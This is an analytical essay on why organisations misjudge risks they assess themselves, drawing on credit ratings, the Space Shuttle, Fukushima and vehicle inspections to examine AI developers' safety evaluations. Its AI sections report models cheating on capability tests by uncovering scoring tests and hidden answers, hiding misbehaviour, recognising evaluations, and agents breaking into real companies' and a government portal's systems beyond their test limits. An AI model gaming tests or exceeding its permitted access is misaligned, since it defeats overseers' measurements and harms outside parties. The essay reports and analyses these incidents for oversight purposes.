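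In the 2009 version of the study, Griffin and Tang report that the agency's model would have allowed AAA ratings on 63.4% of the average CDO. The agency gave them to 75.5%, and 84% of its adjustments were upward. The adjustments were largest for the CDOs with the smallest AAA share under the model. In the bottom fifth, the agency raised that share from 42.6% to 69.4%, while in the top fifth it changed almost nothing.

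Judgment can improve on a model, and the agency said that it also considered the manager's experience, insurance and other features that its model left out. If those features had justified the larger AAA slices, CDOs with big upward adjustments should have held up as well as the rest. Instead, the larger the adjustment, the more likely the agency was to downgrade the AAA slice by July 2009, even after Griffin and Tang allowed for the type of CDO and the year of issue. The features that the agency named also explained little of the adjustments. An unmeasured factor could still account for some of them, but only if it made the agency more generous and also made the security riskier.

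The agency had also relaxed the standard it fed into the model. Before April 2007, 91.2% of AAA-rated CDOs met only its own standard for AA, the next grade down. Given this and the adjustments, Griffin and Tang concluded that the average AAA slice had only enough protection for a BBB rating, near the bottom of what investors regard as safe. In a companion paper, *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (2011), they compared two departments of one agency that had different financial incentives. The department that issued ratings made more favourable assumptions than the one that monitored them afterwards, and the agency was more likely to downgrade CDOs it had rated on those favourable assumptions.

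A bad model and a hidden override call for different checks. An outsider can catch a bad model by rebuilding it, feeding it the same data and examining its assumptions. Griffin and Tang did rebuild the agency's model in a simple form, and the results correlated at 0.82 with the agency's own. Issuers even had free access to the rating software. Anyone who had stopped there would have come away reassured, because the main problem lay in the gap between the model's answer and the published rating, and Griffin and Tang found no document that recorded the gap or even a standard name for it. (The model may have been bad as well. They did not test its assumptions about how likely the underlying debts were to default together.)

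OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can overrule a test score in much the same way. Outsiders can notice such an override only if the developer publishes the threshold it set in advance, the score and the decision.

### What makes an AI assessment opaque

Banks use models to measure risk, whereas AI developers use tests to measure the model itself. A frontier model consists of billions of numbers set by training, not by people, and researchers cannot yet reliably work out its abilities from them. The developer therefore has to infer those abilities from the model's behaviour, just as an outsider would. This widens the range of conclusions that a competent person could defend, though it doesn't in itself favour the developer.

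Outsiders also have difficulty checking the step from a test score to real harm. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models released in July, the two more capable models could find software vulnerabilities and pieces of attacks. In tests, they could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by themselves, and OpenAI concluded that they had not reached its Critical level. To accept that conclusion, an outsider has to believe that the test targets resembled real ones and that a longer or better-equipped attempt would also have failed, and experts could reasonably disagree about both points.

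A third difficulty, evaluation awareness, arises when a model picks up signs that it is in a test and behaves differently because of them. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the family, and observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment". If a model recognises a share q of its tests, then:

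observed score = q × score on recognised tests + (1 − q) × score on unrecognised tests

A model that succeeds 60% of the time when it does not recognise a test, and 30% when it does, will score 45% if it recognises half of them. Someone who sees only that score cannot tell this model from one that never recognises a test and also succeeds 45% of the time in real use. The same problem affects tests of behaviour. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, and was somewhat reassured that this was easy to detect. It warns that it could worry more if it sees much less misbehaviour in future models, because they might have learned to evade detection.

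Developers also use AI models, often their own, to grade test results, because there are too many for people to read. OpenAI forecast how often GPT-5.6 Sol would produce forbidden content by having an automated system label its replies, and it acknowledges that such labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. It estimated that the system would flag about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies as harassment. If the system wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 20,000, those errors would make up more than half of that figure. It could also miss real cases. Comparing two models with the same grader, as OpenAI did, removes some of this error. But a grader from the same family as the model under test may miss the same problems that model does, and an outsider can find these errors only by having people regrade a large sample.

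### One model, three time horizons

METR's main result for GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a measurement can depend on a single scoring rule. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

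| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

A hypothetical example shows why the numbers differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on three and fails four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if the tester excludes those attempts and 60% if cheating counts as success. Only the last rate is above 50%, the threshold that defines the time horizon, so counting cheating as success can move the horizon from well below the length of these tasks to well above it.

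METR's standard method gives no credit to a model that steals the answer, because the model has not done the work. But finding a flaw in the test environment takes skill, and that skill may be the most relevant one in an assessment of hacking ability. Dropping the attempts that involve cheating left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, even though it looks like a neutral choice. Results may also depend on the wording of the instructions, which METR believes can affect how often a model cheats.

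Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is close to the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR published all three results and said that it considered none of them robust. It still concluded that the model had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores that OpenAI supplied and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be correct, but METR had to rely on judgment without a robust measurement. A developer in the same position could have published only the 11.3-hour figure and truthfully called it the result of the standard method. Readers would have had no reason to suspect that another defensible rule gave a figure more than 20 times as high.

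### Testing a copy

AI models should be easier to check in one respect, because a developer can copy a model exactly and test it again with different instructions, different scoring or a repaired test environment. Banks have no equivalent, since they cannot lend to the same firm 1,000 times in 2007 and count the defaults. Repeated testing also reduces random error. A success rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points after 100 independent runs and half a point after 10,000.

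OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol are an example of what this allows. OpenAI took past conversations between users and the earlier model GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and measured how often these replies broke OpenAI's rules. To check the method, it simulated GPT-5.5 in the same way and compared the results with GPT-5.5's record in actual use. The median error was a factor of 1.2. This is better pre-release evidence than German supervisors had about a new loan. The method works because the behaviour it measures, unlike helping someone build a weapon, appears many times in a large sample of ordinary conversations. The comparison also relies on user data that only OpenAI holds.

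Running a test more times does not reduce errors that all go in the same direction. For the model that recognises half of its tests, ten thousand runs would give a very precise 45%, when the right answer is 60%. Rerunning the test also would not settle a disagreement about how to score cheating.

A developer can also make its own assessment easier or harder to check by deciding which outsiders may test a copy of its model. Access would make checking much easier, but Germany's experience with banks suggests that it has limits. Supervisors there had the authority to inspect every bank's risk model before approving it, and the banks' estimates were still too low. Behn and colleagues could show this only because they also had a record of which borrowers later defaulted.

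## Rare disasters and little feedback

Companies default on loans often enough that researchers can check the record. A firm whose product might cause a disaster once in several hundred uses has no such record, so its estimate of the risk could be far too low for years before anything happened to contradict it.

NASA's Space Shuttle, which flew from 1981 to 2011, is a well-documented example. By January 1986 it had completed 24 flights without losing a crew. On the next flight, Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Before the accident, NASA's managers had put the chance of such a loss at around 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers had put it at around 1 in 100.

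If every flight carries the same independent risk p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 24 flights, this is 0.99²⁴, or 0.79, if the engineers were right, and 0.9998 if the managers were right. The 24 successes were therefore only about 1.27 times as likely under the managers' figure as under the engineers'. Someone who first thought the two figures equally likely should have been only 56% confident in the managers' figure after those flights.

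More flights would have helped only slowly. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 100 at 95% confidence takes a run of successes that would have less than a 5% chance of happening if the risk were that high. That means 299 successful flights in a row, since 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05. At nine flights a year, the number NASA managed in 1985, this would take about 33 years. Showing in the same way that the risk was no higher than 1 in 100,000 would take almost 300,000 flights. The 24 flights NASA actually had could rule out only risks above about 12%.

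A single loss is much more informative, because it is 1,000 times as likely if the risk is 1 in 100 as it is if the risk is 1 in 100,000. An assessor who has understated the risk a thousandfold will therefore see little evidence of the error until a disaster happens.

### Four estimates for one engine

The managers' and engineers' figures come from *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the report of the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the American president. Feynman pointed out that if the risk were 1 in 100,000 per launch, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

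He also collected estimates of the chance that the Shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail. NASA's managers claimed 1 in 100,000. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, estimated 1 in 10,000, and engineers at NASA's Marshall centre estimated 1 in 300. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. They were all judging the same engines, so differences in the true risk cannot explain the spread. NASA's managers and Rocketdyne's engineers, who had the most to gain from a low figure, gave the lowest estimates.

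An incentive would produce this pattern, but four estimates are not many, and Feynman did not explain how each group reached its own. The managers were also further from the hardware, so they may have known less. Feynman thought they might have been trying to assure the government of success to protect NASA's funding, or might have sincerely believed their estimate because they communicated so badly with their engineers.

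A firm with few results of its own also has more discretion over whose experience counts as relevant. NASA's range safety officer found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, and that special care might bring the risk slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* describes a study of the risk of launching a space probe that contained plutonium. The study found that rocket boosters like the Shuttle's had failed in about 1 launch in 40, but NASA assumed 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000, as an "engineering judgment". NASA had no flight results to support this improvement of between 25 and 250 times, though there are good reasons to expect safer boosters on a crewed vehicle.

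NASA had an earlier reason to distrust such calculations. According to Jones, an analysis during the Apollo programme put the chance of a successful Moon mission at less than 5%. NASA's administrator feared that "the numbers could do irreparable harm" and stopped the work. Apollo's success then seemed to confirm that NASA didn't need risk analysis.

### What an honest analyst would have missed

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used 30 years of flights and NASA's latest risk model to estimate how dangerous the Shuttle had been at each stage. A presentation by Orr (2015) puts the risk at 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 90 for a flight near the end of the programme. A newspaper report reproduced on collectSPACE, a space-history website, gives slightly different figures of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, including Challenger's last.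 At those rates, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing the first 24 flights safely. It had been lucky, but it took those flights as evidence that the Shuttle was safe.

Even the engineers' figure was therefore about ten times too low. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) estimated how much of the danger a careful analyst could have seen in advance. It removed from NASA's reconstruction what engineers had learned from the losses of the Shuttles Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. Just before Challenger's last flight, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have predicted.

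If the actual risk was 1 in 10, such an analysis would have given about 1 in 50. So honest ignorance accounts for a factor of five, but the managers' figure was too low by a factor of 10,000, which leaves a factor of about 2,000 to explain. Incentives may explain some of it, as may poor communication or the decision not to do a proper analysis. These factors are rough because the reconstruction relies heavily on hindsight, but only a very large error in it would make 1 in 100,000 plausible.

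Hamlin found that the Space Shuttle's risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. It fell substantially only after accidents made those causes obvious.

### Counting meltdowns

Nuclear power has much more operating experience than the Shuttle ever had, yet people still disagree about whether its risk estimates were right. The Reactor Safety Study, which the American government published in 1975, was the first full modern analysis of reactor risk. It predicted that an American reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Benjamin and colleagues compared this with the worldwide record of about 15,000 reactor-years, which includes three core-melt accidents: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Whether the prediction fits this record depends on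 what one counts.

| What counts | Observed rate per reactor-year | Ratio to the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| All three accidents | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| The two accidents in the first 4,000 reactor-years | 1 in 2,000 | 10 |
| Only the accident of a kind the study had modelled (Fukushima) | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 |
| Every reactor that melted, including three at Fukushima | 1 in 3,000 | 6.7 |

Each of these choices can be disputed. Stopping the count soon after the second accident inflates the rate. Leaving out Three Mile Island and Chernobyl makes the study look accurate by ignoring accidents it didn't predict. Counting each reactor separately treats three meltdowns with one cause as independent. Including Chernobyl is also questionable because the reactor was a Soviet design, which an American study had no reason to cover.

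Even with an agreed method, half a century of operation is not quite enough to show from the number of accidents alone that the predicted rate was wrong. Three accidents in 15,000 reactor-years are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any true rate between about one in 24,000 reactor-years and one in 1,700, and the predicted rate falls just inside that range.

The causes of the accidents are more informative. Benjamin and colleagues attribute Three Mile Island mainly to poor control room instruments and Chernobyl to operators' actions that analysts did not model at the time. This looks more like a failure to imagine what could go wrong than like bias. The study was also not a firm's assessment of its own plant.

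### TEPCO's 15.7 metres

In 2002, a Japanese government panel warned that a large tsunami-causing earthquake could strike anywhere along the ocean trench off the country's north-east coast. In 2008, staff at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, calculated that such an earthquake could cause a wave of up to 15.7 metres there. The plant's defences were based on a maximum of 5.7 metres, and its oldest reactors stood on ground only 10 metres above the sea.

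According to the interim report of the Japanese government's investigation committee (2011), TEPCO's senior managers regarded the 15.7-metre figure as hypothetical and doubted that such a wave would come. A new breakwater would have taken about four years and cost tens of billions of yen. The managers asked a civil engineering society to study the method and built no new defences in the meantime. TEPCO gave the figure to the nuclear regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before a tsunami of similar height flooded the plant.

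By then the plant had run for 40 years without a large tsunami, but TEPCO could infer very little from this about how likely one was. The chance of 40 years without one would be 92% if the yearly chance were 1 in 500, and 99.6% if it were 1 in 10,000.

TEPCO chose more study over an expensive remedy when its own calculation produced an alarming estimate. Motivated reasoning could explain that choice, but a cautious engineer might have done the same because the forecast was disputed. The 2011 earthquake was of a different kind and much larger than the one in TEPCO's calculation, so the estimate came close partly by coincidence. Japanese courts have disagreed about whether the estimate should have been enough to prompt action. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay about 13 trillion yen in damages for failing to act, and in 2025 a higher court overturned the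 order.

### When experience makes an expert reliable

TEPCO's managers were relying on experienced people's sense of what was realistic. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) asked when such a sense deserves trust. Kahneman was known for showing how experts go wrong, and Klein for studying firefighters and others whose quick judgments are often good. They agreed that expert intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to provide reliable cues and the expert has had a proper chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the judgment is sound.

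Traders can at least meet the feedback condition because they get results every day, but nobody can meet it for disasters that happen once in a career or less often. An engineer who has seen hundreds of cracks in turbine blades may judge them very well and still have no trained sense of whether a Shuttle will be lost once in 50 flights or once in 5,000. The engineer's confidence about cracks may then carry over to the Shuttle estimate, where it is unwarranted.

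An organisation can create some of the missing feedback itself. Feynman praised the team that checked the Shuttle's flight software. The team was separate from the programmers, took an adversarial attitude to them, and tested their work as a customer would. It treated any error it found as very serious, even though nothing had gone wrong in flight. Feynman saw no sign there of the slowly falling standards he had found in the engines and boosters.

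### Near misses as proof of safety

Rare disasters often come after near misses, and NASA had several with the boosters. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the joints' rubber seals, which were not designed to erode at all. On one flight, the erosion reached a third of the seal's radius. Because a seal in an experiment had failed only when cut one full radius deep, officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load, which shows that the design has failed even though the bridge is still standing.

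NASA treated the engines' turbine blades similarly. Under the original rule, two sample engines had to run without failure for twice the time that NASA wanted to certify. Aviation regulators count a cracked blade as a failure. NASA ended up certifying blades for a running time at which cracks had already appeared. It defended this by counting only a complete fracture as a failure, which no engine had ever had.

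Jones summarises the work of the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who at first suspected misconduct at NASA but later concluded that the people involved sincerely believed they were following the rules. Each time a flight survived with eroded seals, the erosion seemed more normal, so NASA's standards could fall a long way without anyone deciding to lower them. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

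Experiments have produced the same reaction in people with no budget or launch schedule to protect. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked people to judge the manager of a space mission that succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. The manager's decisions were the same each time, but people rated the lucky manager much like the successful one and well above the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, people decided whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through a dust storm. Those who knew that earlier rovers had come through such storms unharmed were more willing to drive on. Their estimates of the probability of damage were no lower, but they considered the same probability less dangerous.

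The description of a near miss also matters. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took more risks after a near miss they saw as a disaster avoided, but became more careful after one they saw as a disaster that almost happened. A firm that writes its own incident reports usually chooses which description to use. The experiments had small stakes, so they do not measure how large the effect is in a company, but they suggest that near misses can make people less careful even without a financial incentive.

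### AI developers have no disasters to count

AI developers are in a worse position to judge their risk than NASA was before Challenger. By December 2026, nobody had recorded a mass-casualty attack that an AI model made possible, or a catastrophe in which people lost control of an AI system. This record is weak evidence about the risk. If a developer has released 30 frontier models without a catastrophe, and each carried the same independent risk, the record rules out only risks above about 10% per model.

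Even that calculation gives too much weight to past safe releases, because the models differed. The Shuttle changed little between its first flight and its 24th, but a new AI model can usually do things that earlier ones could not. The safe release of a model that could not plan a cyberattack is therefore little help in judging one that can. Harm from a model can also take longer to appear. A rocket's success is clear within days, but someone might use a model's advice on pathogens a year later, and investigators might never trace the harm to the model.

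Assessors can underestimate the risk of an immature system by analysing it as though it were mature. Cross and Vesely report in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new launch vehicles have failed significantly more often on early flights than risk analyses predicted. The analyses typically described a vehicle whose early faults engineers had already found and fixed. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the chance of losing a vehicle typically halves after about 40 flights, as engineers fix the faults that flights reveal. AI developers replace their models within months, so they never get to assess one with decades of use behind it, although lessons about monitoring and security can carry over to the next model.

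### Three breaches and how long they took to surface

AI developers do have smaller incidents to learn from. In 2026, several reported that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests or training. These breaches caused limited damage, but they can be used to measure how quickly developers get feedback.

Anthropic's cases began in April. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers, had left its test systems connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with Anthropic. The models had been told they had no internet access. Anthropic started reviewing its records on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. By the next day, Anthropic had found three breaches in 141,006 test runs.

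The fictional target in the most serious incident had the same name as a real internet domain, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7 got into the real company's systems and reached a database holding several hundred rows. It continued its attack even after concluding that the environment was probably real. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour.

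Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, during tests by the same evaluator, Irregular. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Irregular told the affected developers in late July. Google publicly confirmed the breaches on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them.

In the third case, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June (19 June in Australia). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents that the government gave to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that the responsible agency uses for security tips from the public. Staff there first saw the message about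 36 hours later. The prime minister made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time.

| Case | Event | Developer knew | Public knew | Event to discovery | Discovery to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (earliest case) | April | 23–24 July | 30 July | 12–16 weeks | about 1 week |
| Google | May | late July | 18 September | 7–13 weeks | 7–8 weeks |
| OpenAI and Medicare | 18 June | by 12 August | 24 September | up to 8 weeks | at least 6 weeks |

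Rarity did not cause the delay in any of these cases. Anthropic and OpenAI each went looking for breaches only after a more conspicuous incident, although Anthropic's records had contained evidence of the breaches since April. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review it began, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, after the Hugging Face attack.

The victims also provided little feedback. According to Reuters, two of the three organisations in Anthropic's case knew nothing until Anthropic contacted them. Australia's government systems had not detected the Medicare breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the official investigation would examine why.

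A clean record is less reassuring when a developer can miss breakouts. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of breaking out in each of 24 long projects. If the developer notices every breakout, it has only an 8% chance of seeing none. If it notices one in five, it has a 62% chance of seeing none, even though two or three breakouts have most likely happened.

These delays are the ones that came to light, so they may not be typical. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since widened its review to cover tests back to November 2025 and has promised to notify affected parties immediately in future. The company also said it would support mandatory reporting of breaches, which would give developers less control over when they disclose them.

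### From a breach to a catastrophe

Whether such incidents can improve an estimate of catastrophic risk depends on a number that nobody has measured. For catastrophes that start with a breach of this kind:

expected catastrophes per year = near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe

Better monitoring can establish how many near misses occur, but the chance that one escalates into a catastrophe is much harder to estimate. With ten breaches a year, a chance of 1 in 100 means one catastrophe a decade, and a chance of 1 in a million means one every 100,000 years. Ten harmless breaches rule out only escalation chances above about 26%, assuming the breaches are alike and independent. Similarly, NASA knew how often its seals eroded but not how likely erosion was to destroy a Shuttle, and its managers acted as though the chance was close to zero.

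Near misses are more useful for testing the specific claims on which a low estimate rests. At Anthropic, a misconfiguration left test machines connected to the internet, and nobody noticed the resulting breaches for about three months. This is strong evidence against both parts of the argument that a model could not do serious harm during testing because the test systems are isolated and staff would notice an escape. A developer that had relied on this argument to call the risk of losing control very low should have raised its estimate, even if it could not say by exactly how much. The breaches provide almost no evidence about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

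Google took a more reassuring view of its own breaches. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that, according to Google, Gemini stopped itself each time before doing further damage, and the company did not need to announce the breaches because its safety checks had worked as intended. But the test's isolation had failed, and Gemini had already entered three companies' systems by the time it stopped. A model that fails to stop more than half the time could also stop three times in a row. Google may have stronger evidence from its own testing, but on the public facts its explanation resembles the "safety factor of three", because Google is treating the point at which the damage stopped as a measure of how safe the system was.

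Anthropic suspended all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first evidence, which is closer to treating the breach as a near miss. But a capability threshold concerns what a model can do, so a developer can describe such a breach as a fault in the test network and leave its capability determination unchanged. For near misses to change its risk estimate, the developer would have to decide in advance how many breaches, or what kind, would raise that estimate.

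## Competitive pressure on the assessor

Competition can distort a firm's assessment of its own product in two ways. Customers may leave a strict firm for a more lenient rival, or the rival's leniency may become the standard for what counts as acceptable. A firm can lose business within weeks if it judges its product more strictly than its rivals do, while an underestimate of the risk of a rare disaster may go uncorrected for decades.

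Both routes raise C/(sH), the probability of danger above which safeguards costing C are worth having for a developer that would suffer a share s of the harm H. With rivals, the developer also loses business worth L while it builds the safeguards. And if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, a share r of the harm will happen whatever the developer does. The cut-off becomes:

(C + L) / (sH(1 − r))

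With the earlier figures (C = 1, H = 100 and s = 0.1), lost business of 1 raises the cut-off from 10% to 20%. A rival whose model already makes half the harm unavoidable has the same effect, and the two together raise the cut-off to 40%.

L is mostly not a loss to society, since the customers buy elsewhere. But r matters to society too, because safeguards do less good if a rival has already made the harm unavoidable. A developer can therefore make a reasonable argument for relaxing its safeguards, but the argument depends on how accurate its estimate of r is.

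### Strict inspectors lose customers

Moody's and S&P dominated credit rating for most of its history, and regulators had long wanted more competition. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as a third agency, Fitch, became a serious rival, Moody's and S&P's ratings rose, followed market yields less closely and became worse at predicting default. Safer borrowers could explain the higher ratings, but they wouldn't make the ratings worse at predicting default. The study covers only one entrant in one industry, and other changes in the bond market may have contributed.

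New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions. A garage that passes a car may keep a customer whose repairs are worth thousands of dollars a year, and the driver suffers little of the harm from the pollution. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28,001,355 tests at 11,423 facilities. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a higher share of cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer after failing the car, which is direct evidence that strict testing loses business. Garages whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less to competition. New garages, which had few customers, were more lenient than established ones.

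Competition increased leniency significantly more for the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate. These were cars built before 1996, which New York tests at the tailpipe. A mechanic can rig that test with a temporary adjustment or by testing a different car, whereas newer cars report faults through an onboard computer.

Overall, though, one more competitor within 0.2 miles raised the chance of passing by less than 0.1 percentage points, from 93%. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) think the effect was so small because New York was already so competitive that one more garage made little difference. They studied Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each area. About half of the more than 50 local markets had a single firm, and between 2013 and 2024 the government set out to add competitors in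 13 markets.

Barahona and colleagues used more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old to follow the same cars and inspection firms before and after a competitor arrived. The competitor's entry made a car nearly 10 percentage points more likely to pass at the existing firm. For the emissions test alone, the pass rate rose about 5 points from a base of 90%, so these firms rejected about half as many polluting cars as before. The change was largest where a monopoly ended, and further competitors added little. Pass rates began to rise at least six months before the competitor opened. Existing firms knew about the entry roughly a year ahead and seem to have been building a reputation for easy passes.

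Air pollution in the affected markets then rose by about 20%, which suggests that the firms had become more lenient rather than that the cars had improved. That is a surprisingly large increase from a change in inspections alone, so the direction is more credible than the size. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which already had several competing firms, they found almost no effect there either. A study that compares crowded markets with slightly more crowded ones can miss most of the effect of competition.

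### A race that neither station wants

Lenient inspection in Chile is puzzling because the firms gained little from it and each risked losing its licence. They shared a fixed pool of drivers, so leniency could not increase the total number of inspections.

An example with invented figures shows how stations could still all end up lenient. Suppose two stations each earn 10 when both are strict. If one turns lenient alone, it takes customers worth 3 from the other, but it stands out, and the risk of losing its licence costs it 4. It would earn 9 instead of 10, so it has no reason to start. If both are lenient, neither gains customers, but regulators have no strict station to compare them with, so the risk costs each only 2. Each earns 8, and neither has a reason to go back to being strict alone, because it would then earn 7.

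Both outcomes are stable, and both stations prefer the strict one. Barahona and colleagues' model of two competing stations has a similar structure, in which either both firms report honestly or both misreport. They note that, in principle, the firms had every incentive to settle on honesty, but in Chile misreporting appeared as soon as stations faced competition. They conclude that the government should give each area to a single operator or assign each driver to a particular station.

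### When the rival's leniency becomes the standard

In the lenient outcome, each station is lenient partly because the other is. Credit rating agencies provide better evidence of this second route because each recorded its own assumptions before settling on a rating.

*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) compares the inputs that Moody's and S&P used for the same 716 CDOs, which are pools of debt that issuers divide into slices. The agencies' estimates of default probability differed by 30.3% on average, and their estimates of how correlated those defaults would be differed by 57.2%. In a common model, these differences changed the size of the top-rated (AAA) slice by 10.5%. Yet in a larger set of CDOs, where at least one agency had rated a slice AAA, both agencies gave AAA ratings to 96.3% of the money in slices that both had rated.

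Moody's and S&P reached agreement partly by raising the amount of AAA they allowed. When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA than S&P's, S&P allowed about 7% more than its own model did. When S&P's assumptions were more lenient, Moody's went up by about 3.5%. The agencies did not discuss deals with each other, but the investment bank that assembled the CDO could pass selected parts of one agency's views to the other. A former Moody's manager told the official inquiry into the financial crisis that he had managed to refuse only one especially questionable deal, and that the banker then got the desired ratings with another agency's help.

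The adjustments predicted later downgrades, as Griffin and Tang had found for a single agency, which suggests they did not simply reflect something good about a CDO that both agencies knew but only one model captured. When S&P had judged the underlying debts riskier than Moody's had, S&P later downgraded the CDO by more, as if returning to its first opinion.

Griffin and colleagues also considered whether issuers might collect several unbiased ratings and use the most favourable. If two agencies make independent, normally distributed errors, the higher of their two ratings will be too high by 0.56 standard deviations on average. But if issuers were doing this, slices rated AAA by both agencies should have performed better than those rated AAA by only one. They performed worse, although investors had paid extra for the second rating.

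### What carries over from hired assessors

None of these assessors was judging its own product. A garage does not build the cars it tests, and a rating agency does not issue the bonds. Their clients chose them, paid them and could leave after an unwelcome answer. An AI developer has no client who can dismiss it for calling its own model dangerous, so the sizes of the effects in Chile or New York say little about AI. (Boeing, whose engineers helped certify its own aircraft while it competed with Airbus, is closer in this respect.)

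An AI developer's customers are in a similar position to drivers who take their cars to a garage for a smog test. Most want a capable model soon and would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, just as drivers bear only a small part of the harm from smog. They can buy from a rival while the developer adds safeguards, so the developer loses business because of the delay rather than the verdict. A developer also has more to lose than a garage if its product causes harm, which should make it more careful. But a developer that stops for several months may lose its place among the leaders, while a garage loses one customer at a time.

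Competition can also improve an assessment. Griffin and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Xia, who found that S&P's ratings of corporate bonds became better, especially for opaque firms, when it faced competition from Egan-Jones. Investors, who want advance warning of losses, pay Egan-Jones, while issuers pay the larger agencies. This difference could explain why competition from Egan-Jones improved S&P's ratings while Fitch's growth coincided with worse ones, though two cases are too few to be sure. Barahona and colleagues also found some evidence that, beyond a certain number of competitors, more competition brings misreporting back down.

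In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that AI developers can compete on safety. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it can counteract commercial pressure, which he accepts is very real. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, and so leads its rivals to run both races. A practice that recruits can see, such as publishing a policy, also attracts them more easily than a slightly more cautious reading of a test score.

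### What a delay costs an AI developer

Leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to an essay by Amodei quoted in StanislavKrym's LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it by delaying six weeks.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sharply critical newsletter, reports that the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 also warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. The company raised $81.3 billion when it went public the following month. Anthropic has sometimes accepted such losses. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that it held its Mythos model back from February to June and likely gave up much of a lead of several months. The estimate is his own, but it is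 some evidence that competitive pressure does not always override safety.

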